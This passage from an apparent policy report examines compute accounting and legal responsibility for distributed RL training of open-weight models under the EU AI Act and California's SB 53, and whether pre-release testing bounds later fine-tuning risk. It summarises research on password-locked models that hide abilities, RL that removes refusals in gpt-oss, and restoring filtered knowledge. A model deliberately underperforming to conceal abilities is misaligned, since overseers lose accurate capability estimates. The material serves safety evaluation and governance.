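A coordinator can count the compute used by a cluster of identical chips from either the hardware or the tokens. The hardware method needs separate figures for each contributor when the network is made up of gaming cards, rented servers and unknown machines.

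INTELLECT-2's software collects some of this information. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, it detects each machine's GPUs and memory at registration, and the machine then sends regular signals to show that it is still online. An online machine may not be working, though, because it may be downloading new weights or restarting a failed program.

A 10,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on any machine, excluding attention. If four gaming cards need two minutes to generate it and an H100 needs ten seconds, the cards use 48 times as much GPU time for the same answer. A coordinator can therefore estimate the compute from token counts without identifying the machine that did the work, and the validators' fingerprints already provide evidence that the right model generated the text.

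Token counts leave out answers that a contributor started but never uploaded, and they underestimate the compute used for long rollouts unless the coordinator adds the compute for attention. But the coordinator can count tokens in files it already has, whereas it mostly has to guess a contributor's utilisation.

The coordinator would need to keep the following for each file of rollouts:

| Record | Why it matters |
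|---|---|
| Run and coordinator | Shows which model's total the file belongs to |
| Model and weight version | Gives the number of active parameters and allows later checks |
| Tokens read and tokens generated | Gives the amount of computing |
| Validation result and reason for any rejection | Separates fraud from late or badly formatted work |
| Number of times the trainer used each rollout | Gives the training compute |
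| Contributor's address | Shows who supplied the work and helps to find duplicates |

Much of this already exists in INTELLECT-2, because the software needs the contributor's address and the training step to assign questions, and a shared ledger records workers' contributions. The weight version is harder to handle, because an auditor would need the weights that produced a fingerprint to recheck it, and the relay servers kept only the last five versions. At one step every 22 minutes for two weeks, archiving every 62-gigabyte version would take about 57 terabytes. A coordinator could reasonably archive only some versions and keep checksums of the rest.

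### Reused rollouts and changes of coordinator

Suppose the coordinator publishes all 10 billion tokens, and another company trains its own 32-billion-parameter model on a quarter of them. That company probably uses the correct answers for supervised fine-tuning, since RL works best on a model's own recent answers. This training takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company doesn't have to add the 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP that contributors used to generate the data.

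The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That reason makes sense for a company that collects text from the internet, but hardly applies to the original coordinator, which knows which rollouts it ordered. The guidelines make no explicit exception for a developer that publishes its own data, so a coordinator could argue that the exclusion covers its run. The better reading is that the coordinator must still count the rollouts, because they were not public when the trainer used them and they clearly contributed to the model's capabilities.

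If the data stays private and is used in two runs, each model's total should include all the compute used to generate it. If both runs use the same amount of training compute, each total is 1.12 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together the totals come to 2.24 × 10²¹, although the machines performed only 1.6 × 10²¹. This double counting would be a mistake in a national survey of computing, but it is correct for a threshold meant to estimate what one model can do. Splitting the generation compute between the runs would lower a model's legal total whenever someone else trained on the same data, even though the model had not changed.

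Rollouts may also come from a different model, in which case the count should use the parameters of the model that generated them. Generating the 10 billion tokens with a model that has 70 billion active parameters takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than twice what the 32-billion-parameter model would need. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model but includes the compute used to generate private data with it.

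Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that providers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, identify those models. This may help an auditor choose the right parameter count, but the auditor still needs the number of tokens, including discarded ones.

The coordinator can also change during a run. Suppose a starting model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One coordinator adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP, then an unrelated coordinator takes over and adds the same amount, all in parameter updates. The final model's cumulative total includes both additions. But each coordinator added only 20% of the starting model's compute, so neither meets the one-third test, although the whole run added 40%.

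A change of coordinator resembles the chain of modifiers in the previous section, except that the new coordinator continues the same run, with the same task, questions and optimiser state. It would be reasonable to treat the whole run as one modification and to require the old coordinator to hand over its compute records with the weights. Otherwise, the new coordinator may be unable to calculate the total compute.

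California's wording could produce a different result. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) also counts as a frontier developer a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. A coordinator that starts a run planned at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations meets this definition at the outset. If it hands over the run halfway, a second coordinator needs only 6 × 10²⁵ more operations to finish. On the most natural reading, the second coordinator is not a frontier developer, even though it completes and releases the model.

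### Who could answer for the model

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Under the guidelines, when different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. The consortium itself may also be the provider, and the European Commission expects a case-by-case assessment. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) gives the same reading.

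These examples would apply directly to a model that a network trained from scratch. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is above the Commission's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so someone probably has a provider's duties if it reaches the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. *Agora* describes Pluralis-8B, an open run in which 330 contributor nodes and a few operator nodes trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. That run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

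An RL run on a released model creates a new provider only if it counts as a significant modification. INTELLECT-2 added at most about 2% to its starting model's training compute, so it created no new provider under the one-third criterion.

A much larger run shows how the two questions affect each other. Suppose an RL run adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to INTELLECT-2's starting model, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 1,000 contributors supply four-fifths of the added compute by generating rollouts. If the rollouts count, the run adds 57% to the starting model's compute and the coordinator becomes a provider. If the rollouts contribute only indirectly to parameter updates, and the Commission's narrower measure excludes them, the run adds 11% and the coordinator does not become a provider.

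The average contributor in this example supplies 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or less than 0.05% of the starting model's compute. If each contributor were responsible only for its own share, nobody would therefore be responsible for the model.

The table applies the European and Californian texts to the main candidates. Neither the Commission nor a court has decided such a case in these terms, so most of the entries are interpretations.

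| Candidate | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Usually the provider | A frontier developer if it starts or carries out the training and uses enough compute |
| Individual contributor | Probably not, if it works on the coordinator's behalf | Only if its own use of compute is large enough |
| Consortium | Possibly the provider | Depends on whether it counts as a "person" |
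| Network operator | Probably not, if it only supplies the network | Only if it also trains the model or initiates the training |
| Publisher of the weights | Yes, if it developed the model or had it developed | Publication alone is not enough |

In the Commission's example of publication, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the company that hosts the repository is not. By analogy, a network shouldn't become a provider just because it carries rollouts between machines.

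SB 53's definitions don't include "person". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes frontier developers as "entities", which may fit a company or a formal consortium better than a loose group of strangers. The EU's phrase "other body" can more easily include an unincorporated group, though a regulator still has to find someone in the group to contact.

The verb "used" in SB 53 is more naturally read to include contributors' machines, since a coordinator uses them just as a customer uses a cloud company's. If it covered only a developer's own hardware, a company that rented all its chips would be exempt, and companies commonly rent chips. That reading could also leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. In a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a coordinator whose own machines did a fifth of the work would have performed only 4 × 10²⁵.

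Most open networks would face only the lighter Californian duties, which include a basic transparency report when the model is deployed and a report of any critical safety incident within 15 days. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A wealthy company that only contributed GPUs wouldn't bring a small coordinator above that limit, because an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it.

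### Cloud customers, contractors and contributors

A cloud company that rents out GPUs is not normally considered the developer of the models its customers train on them. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts for Composer 2, for example, but Cursor set the task, trained the model and released it. The European Commission similarly treats a company as a model's provider if it has another company develop the model on its behalf and places the model on the market.

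A contributor to INTELLECT-2 has less influence than many contractors. The software assigns the questions and the weights the contributor must use, and the trainer selects which rollouts to use. Counting the contributor's rollouts toward the coordinator's total therefore follows ordinary practice for outsourced work.

A cloud company, however, normally has a contract with its customer and knows whom to bill, while a coordinator may know a contributor only by a cryptographic address. A contractor usually must keep its client's material confidential and can face legal action if it does not, whereas the coordinator of an open run sends working copies of the model to strangers.

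Under SB 53, giving a third party access to a frontier model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so sending weights to contributors during training probably wouldn't trigger the transparency report. A large developer would still have to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, which would be hard to do convincingly if anyone with four gaming GPUs could get a copy by joining the run.

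The position in the EU is less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A coordinator could rely on this exclusion during training. But if anyone can register and download the current weights, a regulator might reasonably ask whether the model is already available to the public.

Hosted RL services also complicate the cloud comparison, because the customer chooses the task but the service may keep the weights and give the customer access only through an interface. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the downstream company modified the model, and gives fine-tuning through an interface as its example.

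### Control in three open networks

Participation in Prime Intellect's protocol is permissionless, but each run has a formal owner. Jaghouar and colleagues describe a ledger that records who owns the "compute pool" and what each worker contributed. The owner and the workers sign transactions with cryptographic addresses, which links their actions to the ledger. A central program called the orchestrator invites machines, gives them tasks and can restart their work.

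The run's owner in this ledger has a technical role, which doesn't by itself determine who has legal rights in the weights. Prime Intellect controlled the trainer and decided which version to publish as INTELLECT-2. Contributors had copies of intermediate versions but could change the official one only by submitting rollouts that passed the checks.

Covenant-72B spread the work more widely. In each round, a validator scored participants' proposed changes to the model and selected which to combine. Every participant applied the selected changes, so they all had the same new version, and each held the optimiser state on its own GPUs. Anyone who left the run could therefore have continued training alone, whereas a contributor to INTELLECT-2 would have had to start a new optimiser.

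The developers of Covenant-72B nevertheless made the main decisions. They chose the architecture and data, extended the learning-rate schedule when participation was lower than expected, and later reduced the size of the updates when progress slowed. They also carried out the final supervised fine-tuning themselves, outside the open run. They released the weights under an Apache licence, which allowed anyone to use and modify the model, so they controlled only the official version.

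The run depended on a separate organisation's network. Covenant AI used a subnetwork of Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for contributing computing. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI later left the network, and that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the network's public image suggested. Covenant AI said that it had lost token payments and moderation rights. Nobody had independently confirmed the accusations when the report appeared.

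If the accusations are true, a network operator can make it hard for a project to keep paying its participants. That is considerable power, but it is different from deciding what the model learns. If an operator used that power to choose the training data or block a release, the case for calling it the coordinator would be much stronger.

Pluralis-8B shows that contributors don't always need a full copy of the model. Agora uses pipeline parallelism, in which machines hold different layers and pass intermediate results between them. A participant with only some of the layers can't run the model alone. The operators may therefore have more exclusive control over the complete weights than Prime Intellect had, even though contributors took part in the training itself.

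### The case for making the coordinator responsible

Responsibility should rest with the person or body that decides what may change the weights and whether to release them, because they are in the best position to test the model, keep a complete count of the compute and stop the run. In the runs described above, that is the coordinator. Assigning responsibility to everyone who possesses the weights would include every INTELLECT-2 contributor, and assigning it by hardware ownership would split one model's compute into hundreds of small shares.

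A coordinator that chooses the questions and the validation checks should count the compute used for its own training and for generating every rollout it accepts, no matter whose machines generated the rollout or whether the trainer later used it. Contributors who submit rollouts honestly would be responsible for them only if they had some further role, such as choosing the task or releasing a modified version of the model.

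The strongest objection is that a run may have no coordinator in this sense. Jaghouar and colleagues plan to replace Prime Intellect's central orchestrator with a peer-to-peer system. According to BTC-ECHO, people around Steeves have announced a plan to tie ownership of Bittensor's subnetworks more closely to locked tokens. If software selected the updates, token holders voted on the task and every participant had the finished weights, no single participant could stop the run, and the people with the most votes might change from week to week.

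Covenant-72B suggests that large runs still need more direction than this. Its developers had to adjust the schedule twice during training, and someone had to choose the data and prepare the release. But this was only one pretraining run, and RL with automatic scoring may need less intervention.

If a run did work this way, the EU could treat the collaboration as the provider, though fining a group with no bank account would be difficult. The party that first offered the model commercially under its own name would be easier to find, but it may have had no part in the training and may lack the records needed to calculate the compute. SB 53 would be even harder to apply, because no token holder would individually have used 10²⁶ operations and a court might not regard the group as a person.

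## Whether tests before release bound the risk of later training

A company that adds 5% to a released model's training compute will usually have no duties as a provider in the EU, and its own compute will almost never reach the American thresholds. Protection against a dangerous result then depends largely on what the releaser learned from testing the model before publishing it. Those tests cover the model on one date, after a limited amount of extra training, but anyone with a copy can keep training it.

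### Why a low score is not an upper limit

Let R(M, c) be the highest score that model M could reach on some measure of dangerous ability after further training with compute c, using the best methods, data and tools available. Testers who spend compute e get a result r. They can't do better than the best possible result, and extra compute never lowers that result, so whenever c is at least as large as e,

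r ≤ R(M, e) ≤ R(M, c).

The releaser wants to know whether R(M, c) stays below some danger level T. If r is above T, R(M, c) is too, and the test is reason enough to stop the release. If r is below T, R(M, c) could still be above or below T.

A low result becomes reassuring only with further assumptions:

- **Budget:** nobody will spend much more than e, or extra compute would add little.
- **Method:** the testers trained the model about as well as anyone could.
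- **Data and tools:** later modifiers won't have better training problems, better software or a stronger model to learn from.
- **Measurement:** the score reflects the harm that the releaser is worried about.
- **Time:** all of this stays true for as long as people use the weights.

Tests that modify the weights give a lower bound on R(M, c), as defined above, though usually a much closer one than ordinary tests give. They give an upper estimate only for modifiers who have less skill, compute and data than the testers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also argue that ordinary tests show only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, but their claim that tests that modify the weights provide "tighter upper bounds" is too generous by this definition.

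Choosing c is also difficult. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources close to those of a model developer. The relevant c is the most that anyone will spend on a version that then spreads, rather than the typical user's budget, because one well-funded group can train a dangerous version and publish it for everyone else. In a distributed run, that amount can be more than any one party could pay for, because outside contributors can supply most of the compute.

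### Recovering abilities that a model hides

Early work on testing by training examined whether testers could find an ability that a model already had but didn't show. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For instance, they trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to solve problems normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

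A few good examples were usually enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

RL was less reliable. In one method, the locked model generated 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of its ability to program and to find faults in code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the weak model it was imitating almost never solved a problem correctly, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce.

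These results support the assumption about method when testers have good examples. Without them, testers can miss an ability that a later modifier could recover with very little compute. This is most likely when a model is better at a task than the people testing it, since they can't write the examples themselves. The gap between r and R(M, c) can therefore be large even when c is small.

Greenblatt and colleagues note that their experiments don't measure what a model might gain from tools or from very large training runs that teach it something new. Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find than ones researchers planted. In a small experiment with models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training, recovering it took two to four times as much data.

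### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on compute, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

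The researchers first used RL to stop the model refusing harmful requests, which reduced its general ability only slightly. They then trained one version on biology tasks with web access and another on hacking exercises.

The extra training made a big difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused to answer, while the further-trained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

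Wallace and colleagues compared the further-trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The further-trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal biology test and lower on the others. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

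The hacking version, trained on 264 exercises, improved very little, and its gain on harder, professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training.

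This is much better evidence than a test of the published version alone. OpenAI used its own RL methods, which were probably better than those of nearly any attacker at the time, so the assumption about method was reasonable. The model had also already undergone extensive RL, so a little more was less likely to produce a sudden large gain.

The other assumptions are weaker. The margin in the biology comparison is uncertain, because OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology only a month earlier. The training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also used simple tools and say that more elaborate ones might have improved the results.

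The weak hacking scores may understate the risk from later training. The researchers attribute most of the failures to general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Someone who later trains the model to be a better programming assistant might fix these problems and unintentionally make it a better hacker.

The budget assumption in OpenAI's scenario is weak too. At Denain and Wu's prices and 10% utilisation, $1 million to $10 million buys about 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. Cursor probably used three to ten times the top of that range to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, if its statements about compute refer to FLOP. Cursor is a software company with a product to sell, but its spending shows that modifiers can exceed the assumed budget.

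### Removing knowledge before release

Filtering pretraining data is meant to lower R(M, c) itself by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they removed documents likely to contain biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

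They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but did not restore the knowledge that had been filtered out.

By the standard formula, the longest attack took 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the pretraining compute. It ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $100 or less at Denain and Wu's prices. The experiment is good evidence that a modifier can't restore the knowledge cheaply, but it doesn't show what a million-dollar run could do. A larger run would also need more text on the subject, which might be harder to get than the compute.

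O'Brien and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions about facts, which don't test whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The filtered models could also answer questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard after pretraining helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied documents.

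The result for gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources and filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found no clear difference in biology. This is consistent with the other experiment, because halving a source still leaves the model plenty to learn from.

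Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering training data works best for whole technical fields and less well for general tendencies, such as toxic language, or very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether filtering can limit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make this expensive.

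Filtering training data is likely to limit later RL more effectively in biology than in hacking. A program can check whether an attempt at a hacking exercise worked, so a model can gain skill by practising, without new text. Biology has far fewer tasks that a program can check, and a model that lacks the basic facts will rarely produce a good answer to reinforce.

### Predicting a long run from a short one

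Testers could try to estimate R(M, c) without doing the full run, for example by sampling the starting model many times. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, as Yue and colleagues argue, the share of problems that the starting model solves at least once in thousands of attempts should be close to the most that RL can achieve.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. If a later run made all those rare solutions reliable, the model could reach about the same score in one attempt. Their own RL run fell far short of that. A high pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) therefore suggests what further training might make reliable, but not how much training it would take.

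The method can also underestimate the risk. If a model finds a solution once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of producing it. An RL run of 10²³ FLOP, with the roughly 39 million rollouts estimated earlier, would produce about 390 successes on problems of this difficulty even if the model didn't improve during the run, and training could reinforce each one. NVIDIA's ProRL model also still outperformed its starting model on the Boxnet puzzle at 8,192 attempts, so sampling the starting model doesn't reliably bound what training can achieve, even with many attempts.

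Another approach is to start the RL run, fit a curve to the early results and extend it. Khatri and colleagues' formula shows why this is risky. Take two possible runs that both start at 10% and reach 20% when the testers' budget runs out. One has a ceiling of 40% and the other a ceiling of 90%:

| Compute, as a multiple of the test budget | Score with a 40% ceiling | Score with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
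| 0.25 | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 84.8% |

Both curves use B = 1. During the test, their scores never differ by more than a point, which is about the size of the random error on 1,000 problems. At 100 times the compute, they differ by 45 points. If the danger level were 50%, the testers couldn't tell whether further training would cross it.

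A longer test narrows the range of curves that fit the results, and a curve fitted to early results can help predict a run about twice as long. But a developer releasing a model may need to predict a run ten or a hundred times as long, by someone who uses a different method.

Changes in method can do more than extra compute. Higher numerical precision alone raised the performance ceiling in one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and a model trained with TailRL learned to navigate mazes where the usual objective failed. Someone who had fitted a curve to the usual method's results would have predicted almost no progress on those mazes.

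New tools can have a similar effect, and a test can't include tools that don't exist yet. Much of the biology gain in gpt-oss came from web access and the removal of refusals. Web access hardly helped with hacking, and the model didn't try to browse in 74% of hacking attempts. A different tool, such as software that divides a long task among several copies of the model, might have helped more.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

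### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

In early 2026, Casper and colleagues named OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Government institutes tested several open-weight models in 2026, though not always before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out. It found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also tested the model's resistance to prompts designed to get around its safeguards, but noted that people who run the weights themselves can get around those safeguards.

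Testing started earlier for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest leading models in preliminary cyber tests.

Eleven days is very little time to estimate R(M, c), and people who modify the model after release have no such deadline. Even with access to the weights, a team with 128 GPUs could do only about 34,000 GPU-hours of training in that time, less than a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1's post-training.

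Further RL can quickly make a test out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, five weeks after CAISI finished testing its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), both models have the same 700-billion-parameter base, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to more RL and new artificial training environments.

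The improvement seems to have been large. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of developing working attacks, only those two did better among the models Z.ai tested.

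These are the company's own results, and CyberGym isn't the test that CAISI used, so the size of the change since GLM-5.2 is uncertain. An outside modifier would also lack Z.ai's training environments and its knowledge of the model. Still, the case is close to what a releaser has to worry about, because a few months of further training of the same base model apparently moved it close to the best closed models in a dangerous field.

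Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed the weights by two weeks for safety testing. A staged release lets testers find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. It doesn't show how risky later training could make the model unless the testers train it too.

### How long a safety margin lasts

If a test can't give an upper limit, a releaser can leave a margin between the tested score and the danger level. The margin has to cover what the testers missed and what later training might add. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the releaser can't monitor use or withdraw access. They treat the size of the difference as a matter of judgement and give no number.

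The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides one way to think about the margin in terms of time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
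| 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it relies on few such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI's internal tests found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

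Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses external data to put the general gap at four to eight months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year.

The 4-to-7-month figure compares different models, so it can't replace an estimate of R(M, c) for one model. It is more useful for judging how much difference a release makes. If further training would bring a released model to a level that other open-weight models will reach within half a year anyway, the release brings the danger forward by about that long. Defenders may be able to fix many known weaknesses in half a year, so delaying the danger still has value.

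This reasoning gets weaker if every developer relies on it. Each release can seem harmless compared with the models already available, even as available models as a group approach the danger level. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

The gap could also be shorter in practice than estimated. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, and believes it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also gave each model the same number of tokens, although token prices differ. At list prices, one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make almost twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

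Open-weight developers may not keep up with every advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months, they would match these two between August and November, but AISI says its results don't predict this. Kimi K3's weak results in July suggest a longer gap, while Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 in August suggest a shorter one.

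Training a model to be as harmful as possible is still the best available way to estimate the risk of releasing it. On the biological-threat questions, testing gpt-oss without further training would have given a score of zero, and neither sampling nor curve fitting has proved reliable enough to replace a training run. But the estimate holds only for the compute, data and tools that the testers used, and it should include the date of the test. A releaser in 2026 could reasonably assume that a margin in cyber ability will last months rather than years. Retesting the weights later with better methods would show how much of the margin is left, but the releaser could not recall the copies by then.

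## What releasers owe for later training by others

Tests before release can't rule out that later training will make a model dangerous, so a releaser publishes weights knowing that some risk remains. If a modified version causes harm, people may ask whether the releaser acted wrongly, a regulator may ask whether it took the precautions the law requires, and a court may have to decide whether it must compensate the victims. The answers can differ because a careless release may break no rule, and a company may owe compensation under no-fault liability even if it was careful.

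### The moral arguments

One argument for holding releasers responsible for later training is that they can predict it. Developers publish weights partly so that others will train them, and methods for removing refusals are widely known. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models may be too risky to release openly, at least at first, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. The releaser is also better placed than almost anyone else to test the model, because it knows what the training data contained, already has the chips and software for RL, and can still decide not to publish.

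The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued the opposite in 2024, when he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that lawmakers should regulate the application rather than the motor's maker. On this view, someone who trains a model to do harm makes a free choice and should answer for it.

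Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should assess how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do using closed models or a web search. They found that much of the research on misuse had not done this. They also list benefits of openness, such as more innovation, easier scientific study and less concentration of power.

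How much weight these arguments deserve depends on how much the modifier did. Suppose the starting model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-V3. The costs below assume H100s at 10% utilisation and Denain and Wu's rental prices:

| Compute added | FLOP | Rental cost | Modifier's share of the finished model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 × 10²¹ | $13,000–25,000 | 0.1% |
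| 30% | 9 × 10²³ | $3.8–7.6 million | 23% |
| 300% | 9 × 10²⁴ | $38–76 million | 75% |

Thousands of companies and many individuals could afford the 0.1% run, so the releaser should expect such runs and could do several itself before publication. If such a run produces a dangerous model, most of the model's ability probably came from the release. Ng's analogy is weak here because the released weights are more like a nearly finished bomb than a motor. The exception is a modifier who has something the releaser could not reasonably have had, such as a rare dataset or the answers of a much stronger model.

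The releaser can foresee that someone will train on the scale of the 30% run, but not what they will train for. Repeating the run for every dangerous field would be very expensive. The modifier has millions of dollars and can pay for its own tests. It seems fair to expect the releaser to find out what cheap training brings out and publish a warning, and the modifier to test the rest.

A modifier who adds 300% of the original training compute could have pretrained a similar starting model with a third of what it added, if it had the data and skill. The release saved it money but may not have determined whether the dangerous model would exist, so the argument from independent choice is strongest here. But if the modifier used all the added compute to train the model in programming, and the model then helped someone make a biological weapon with knowledge it had from the start, the releaser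 would bear much of the blame. The share of compute is only a rough guide to responsibility, and matters less than who supplied the ability used to cause harm and who could have noticed it in time.

Comparisons of added risk should also take later training into account. If $25,000 of training makes the new model dangerous, the releaser should compare that with the cost of bringing other public models to the same level. If that cost is also $25,000, the release adds little risk. If it is $7 million, the release puts the dangerous ability within reach of far more people, even if the models score the same on the day of publication.

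### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act exempts developers from some duties if they publish a model openly. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission portal, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The developer then needs neither the documentation nor an EU representative, and the same is true of a modifier that publishes its model openly.

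The exemption is partial. Like the Act, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempts open models from its transparency commitments but applies its copyright commitments to every general-purpose model. Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. This makes sense because publishing a model's weights gives other companies some of the information they would otherwise need from documentation, but doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The releaser of a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP therefore normally has no duty under the Act to consider what later training might do, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

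### What the Code of Practice asks about later training

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of meeting their duties. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, deals with later training in several places:

- The developer's safety margin must allow for improvements in ability after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do.
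- Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model.
- The developer must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.
- It must update that report if the model's abilities change materially, for example through further post-training.

Reports must also cover changes that affect systemic risk more widely. One of the Code's examples is a training technique that makes distributed training materially more efficient or feasible. A signatory that found a much more efficient way to run RL over the internet should therefore tell the AI Office.

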